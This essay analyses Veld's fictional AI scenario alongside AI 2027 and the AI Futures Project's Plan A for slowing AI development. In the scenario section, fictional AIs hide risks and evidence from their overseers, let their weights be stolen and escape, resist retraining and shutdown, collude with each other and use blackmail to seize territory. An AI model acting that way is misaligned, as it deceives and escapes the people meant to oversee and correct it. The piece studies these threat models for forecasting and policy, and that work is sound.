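In Veld's scenario, the fictional companies NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. In AI 2027, the nearest American competitors are at least three months behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and, as in AI 2027, catches up by stealing Agent-2, which it adapts into a model called Deep-1. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important. These smaller changes make it harder to tell which premise produces which result.

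Competition pushes the companies to sell their best models early. In mid-2027 a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model had identified the risk but not reported it. After protests in several states, Congress requires the leading companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing.

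Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than its competitors do, and adopts neuralese only once NeuroMorph's research on reading neural networks helps it avoid the bad behaviour it had seen before. The resulting model, Elara-3, is aligned.

Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September, as misaligned as in AI 2027, and makes plans in case the company catches it. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4 does much of the company's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the theft. Escaping on its own would have left it with few chips, no allies and no excuse if anyone noticed.

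At DeepCent, Deep-1 already handles security and writes the training code. It is also misaligned and secretly contacts the stolen copies of Agent-4. The two AIs place hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's operations, so that neither can seize power without the other. Deep-1 improves so much with Agent-4's help that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, and NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

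Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world before China freezes its own copies as a precaution.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. By then the three leading American companies have merged into one, and no one has yet proposed a treaty. The government merges the companies as soon as it fears losing to China, as it does in AI 2027's slowdown ending, so starting with more American companies does little to keep power divided.

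### Agent-4 finds new hosts

On 5 November Agent-4 leaks its weights to every platform it can reach. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down because it refused to serve American domination. It offers them military and technical help and promises that they can unplug it whenever they like. It has learned to protect its goals from being changed, so it doesn't fear retraining.

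The United States threatens trade restrictions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let American auditors check their datacentres for signs of Agent-4. Its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, get limited votes on the Oversight Committee, covering anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. No foreign government has such a vote in AI 2027.

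More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the offer and begin using Agent-4. The MIRI author had expected something similar when criticising AI 2027. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorist groups, and governments then rely on it more to fight crime. Some governments put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it hacks into the military software of others.

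A dozen more countries now have one of the world's best AIs, but all of them run Agent-4, which is loyal to itself. Although this looks much more multipolar than AI 2027, it adds only Agent-4 to the contest for power, and the countries lose some of their independence.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Waiting would lower that chance because the United States has far more chips and Elara-3 would soon overtake them, so they decide to provoke a crisis. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

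American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to by pointing out that the AIs behind the threats fear retaliation less than people would. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't start a war large enough to give them control, and contact Elara-3 directly.

### Three AIs divide space

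Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell Elara-3 that they have conventional and biological weapons and will use them if they have to. They don't care much about Earth, so they offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes there in return for most of space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government.

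Elara-3 tells the White House everything. The other two AIs tell their host governments only about a public arms control treaty, much as DeepCent-2 does in AI 2027. All three design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements, but factories need most of a year to make enough chips for it.

Until then, governments enforce the treaty by switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train new AIs on them. Companies had been using only 13% of the total to serve customers, so the 10% left on can do about three-quarters of that work, but the economy is still in disarray.

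Intelligence agencies hope that less than 5% of the computing power is hidden. Even that could be up to half the amount running legally, and the hidden chips could be used to train new AIs. The treaty survives this period partly because all three AIs advise their governments to keep it.

By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. In the following decades, China's government and other authoritarian governments fall, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for their three-quarters of space.

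| | AI 2027's slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies | OpenBrain, at least three months ahead | Three, within a month of each other |
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain shuts it down | It escapes and spreads |
| AIs that make the deal | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Deep-2 and Agent-4 |
| American share of space | Most of it | A quarter |
| Enforcer | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
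| Government on Earth | World government led by the United States | World government led by the United States |

Adding contenders changes the shares, but there is still only one enforcer. The smaller American share comes more from Agent-4's escape than from the number of companies. The escape gives China a much better AI and Agent-4 an army of its own. The extra companies help the United States, because one of them has an aligned AI ready when the President shuts Agent-4 down.

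It is less clear how much we can learn about the real world from the repeated ending. Veld was surprised that his scenario ended so much like the slowdown ending. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many countries, but both "ran into various problems", which he doesn't describe. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and doesn't know whether he kept returning to it for lack of imagination or because the world works that way.

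He also considers it plausible that the deal would have collapsed in 2028, leading to a world war and an attempted AI takeover. He chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model, so the scenario gives little evidence about how often such deals would hold.

### Would Elara-3 really accept a quarter?

Veld concedes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength would justify. He says this is because Elara-3 is reluctant to cause death and destruction and, like the people it represents, is averse to risk. It would rather have a small part of the universe for certain than risk losing everything.

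We can work out how averse to risk Elara-3 would have to be to accept the offer. Suppose its side would win a war with probability 0.9, and that it would lose 0.1 by fighting, on a scale where having everything is worth 1. War is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a quarter of the universe were worth only 0.25 to Elara-3, it should refuse the offer and fight.

Risk aversion makes a small guaranteed share more valuable. A common way to model this is to value a share *x* at *x*ᵃ, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and a lower *a* means more aversion to risk. Elara-3 accepts a quarter if 0.25ᵃ is at least 0.8, which requires *a* to be at most ln 0.8 / ln 0.25, or about 0.16.

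This is extreme caution. Someone with an *a* of 0.16 would take a guaranteed 2% of the universe over a coin flip for all of it.

The 0.9 is only an inference from the misaligned AIs' estimate that they have a 10% chance of takeover. Veld gives no figure for Elara-3's chance of winning, and a failed takeover could still leave both sides in ruins. If the chance of mutual ruin were 30%, Elara-3's side would have only a 60% chance of a victory worth having. The next table shows how much this matters, keeping the cost of war at 0.1.

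| Chance that Elara-3's side wins | Highest *a* at which it accepts a quarter | Guaranteed share it would value as much as a coin flip for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 35% |

At 0.6 the deal no longer looks strange, because many people would take a guaranteed quarter of the universe over a coin flip for all of it.

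The calculation also leaves out Earth, which Elara-3 keeps under the deal. Suppose the people it serves care more about Earth than about distant galaxies and put a fraction *e* of the total value on Earth. The deal is then worth *e* + 0.25(1 − *e*) to them, even without risk aversion. This reaches 0.8 when *e* is about 0.73. That is a large share for one planet, but it may be closer to how voters in 2027 would think than an *a* of 0.16.

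These adjustments can explain why Elara-3 would accept a quarter of space, but not why it couldn't get more. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect only a one-in-ten chance of winning, so by the same reasoning they should accept much less than three-quarters. They are also running out of time, which usually weakens a negotiator.

Their main advantage is that they can threaten human lives, which Elara-3 cares about, while Elara-3 has little to threaten them with except defeat. Having the only loyal AI helps the United States win in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but here that loyalty makes its AI easier to blackmail.

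### What Kokotajlo and Veld took from the scenario

Kokotajlo thought that so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, was a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. Either could leave one power in control, with no treaty.

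He also admitted a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, he wrote, but realistically it would probably find some way to resist. The slowdown ending therefore needs more luck than it seemed to.

Veld's own conclusions are mostly about companies that are close together. They race harder, sell powerful models sooner and produce a wider variety of AIs. He thinks selling models early probably helps, because the public and the government find out what AI can do while they can still respond. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

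The effect of variety is harder to judge. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of aligning its most powerful AI, independently of the others. Going from one company to three raises the chance that at least one AI is aligned from 30% to 66%, but it also raises the chance that at least one is misaligned from 70% to 97%. The most likely result with three companies, at 63%, is a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs, which is what Veld describes.

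Real companies use similar methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Veld is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, which is partly why Elaris succeeds.

When aligned and misaligned AIs compete, each kind has advantages. Veld thinks an aligned AI can prove its case more easily because it is telling the truth, and that it can expect help from people who believe it. The United States uses its computing power on Elara-3's behalf, which lets Elara-3 overtake Agent-4. But an aligned AI has to ask permission and avoid doing harm, while a misaligned one can break the law, lie and use whichever weapons are hardest to defend against. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won with more time.

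He also argues that honesty can carry over from one model to the next. An honest model tells its developers when its training is going wrong, so they can fix it before building its successor. Governments that consult an honest AI make better decisions, while those that consult Agent-4 get steadily worse advice. This difference could widen a gap between countries even if their AIs were equally capable.

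### Readers' objections

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised several problems with the deal. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that the weapons they have been trying to hide are real. This is the problem of private information from Fearon's theory of war. Elara-3 already suspects that they have these weapons, but it should want better evidence before giving up three-quarters of space.

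The same reader asked why other countries would sign a public treaty in which the United States gives up its advantage for no obvious reason. Veld replies that their leaders think the treaty is narrower than it is, are easy for the AIs to trick, and have few alternatives except war. This is fairly convincing for countries that Agent-4 already advises. Many of them had also been demanding that the United States stop, so the treaty gives them what they asked for.

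Another reader thought the scenario neglected a war over chips, in which countries that expected to lose the race might attack chip factories even if this hurt their own AI programmes. In the scenario, Iran attacks a datacentre, but nobody attacks the factories. Agent-4 settles for a deal because American computing power is about to defeat it, so an attack that slowed the supply of new American chips might have given it a reason to wait.

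A third objection was that the Oversight Committee wouldn't really control the result. As Consensus-1's work became more complex, the committee could do no more than approve decisions it had no way to check. The objection also applies to AI 2027, but Veld's committee is in a weaker position because two of the three AIs that designed Consensus-1 were hostile to it.

A reader on the scenario's page doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change American policy, and guessed that it would take about 10,000. The White House accord of September 2026 came without a disaster on that scale, but it is voluntary, whereas in the scenario Congress passes a law.

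### A plan to keep more than one power

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* changes what governments do in order to prevent all of this. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, who worked on AI 2027, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead and published it on 9 July 2026. They present Plan A, the plan it describes, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

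Larsen told Axios that superintelligence should arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal at heart, an old and simple idea. Most of the plan is about how to make such a deal work between countries that expect each other to cheat.

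Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but isn't a listed author, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then find the existing chips and move them into secure datacentres that both countries can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training AIs there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

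In the mid-2030s, AI development stops at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. For the next several years, enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Nobody has to trust them completely, because AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do. The datacentres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, which would block Agent-4's escape route in Veld's scenario. If an AI escaped anyway, people would be prepared to bargain with it.

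### How many powers does Plan A leave?

During the 2030s there are at least two centers of power. The United States and China each keep their own government, companies and weapons, and either can leave the deal. The plan also relies on a form of deterrence called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, some datacentres and a share of the wealth. They have little say, and Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He thinks the deal could work without them because no other country can do much with AI. He may be right about the AI race, but Russia and other nuclear powers could still resist an order they disliked.

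Keeping AI capabilities level isn't enough to keep two powers equal. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times higher after ten years. The plan therefore restricts AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor. In AI 2027, such zones help the AIs arm both countries, but under the plan each country can see what the other is building.

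The number of powers after 2040 is less clear. Once people are very confident that AIs are aligned, they give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The President and China's leader still make everyday policy, but AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons and could stop a coup. The handover is partly meant to prevent the deal from ever breaking down.

By Bostrom's test, this could create a singleton. If no country could leave the deal or overrule the AIs that protected it, those AIs would be the highest authority, even if there were several of them and they rarely interfered. If each country's AIs answered only to that country, two or more powers might remain, each with very reliable guards. Alexander expects different countries to give their AIs different values and the AIs to bargain over conflicts. That is compatible with either outcome.

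Plan A may therefore only delay single control, not prevent it. The delay would still matter a great deal, because people would have ten years to decide what the AIs should protect, and China's government would be a party to the agreement rather than the victim of a secret one. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion that countries agree on a singleton before any of them has a decisive lead.

It also means a lot depends on the handover. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a defender who helped write the plan conceded that making AIs wise enough for this may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about the problem more carefully.

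### How it guards against concentrated power

In AI 2027 a small committee controls the only aligned superintelligence. Plan A's main protection against this is to have several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An executive with a secretly loyal AI would then face other companies and countries with AIs about as capable. The public would also have access to the AIs.

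Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. This would make it harder to secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person. It would also spread successful alignment methods, including to China, which could then avoid being betrayed by its own AI as it is in the slowdown ending.

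But publishing research gives a hidden project most of the ideas it needs. The plan accepts this risk in return for less secrecy, so it relies heavily on controlling the chips.

Politics could also undo the plan. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal power and voters dislike the companies. The reader doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it under private control.

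This is a strong objection, because the President merges the American companies to beat China in both the slowdown ending and Veld's scenario, and a deal with China would remove that reason. But the temptation to control something so powerful would remain, and a government that already inspected every large datacentre would find a takeover easier.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. They could find the largest datacentres by their electricity use, which is as high as a city's, and sales records would help locate most of the rest. The devices that would monitor the chips in use need another year or two of work.

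The remaining 1.5% is much less dangerous than the hidden chips in Veld's scenario, where they could have half as much computing power as all the legal ones running. Under Plan A the inspected datacentres stay on, so they would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones.

A secret project could ignore the limit on capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country using its hidden chips to build the most dangerous military AI it could would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan can't go on forever, partly because of this estimate and partly because better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, at which point inspectors couldn't find every project.

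Treaties also tend to fail. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan is to finish the alignment work before its own deal fails.

The decade is an unreliable basis for the schedule. *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. If a secret project needed only five years, the country running it could have superintelligence while the other was still obeying the limit, so a deal meant to preserve two powers could leave only one.

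### Would the two governments agree?

Alexander says China's agreement is one of the parts of the plan its authors spent the most time trying to justify. They simply assume that the United States makes good decisions, but they have other countries behave as they realistically would. China's leaders would have reason to accept because they are losing the race, and the deal would enforce a tie.

In a discussion of the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan accepted that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States might then want a deal more. The side that is falling behind generally has more reason to want one, so the difficulty is persuading the side that is ahead.

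AI 2027 suggests the same problem. In both the race and slowdown endings, China wants both sides to slow down and the United States refuses. Plan A assumes that the most damaging refusal in AI 2027 doesn't happen. This is reasonable in a recommendation to American policymakers, but the plan gives little reason to expect them to follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. He made his case to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

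The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to a Reuters report that month. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could help in a crisis like the one in Veld's scenario, where both governments need to know whether a person or an AI ordered an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Plan A would require both governments to open their datacentres and chip factories to each other's inspectors, and to agree on a limit on AI capabilities that would constrain the leading side first.
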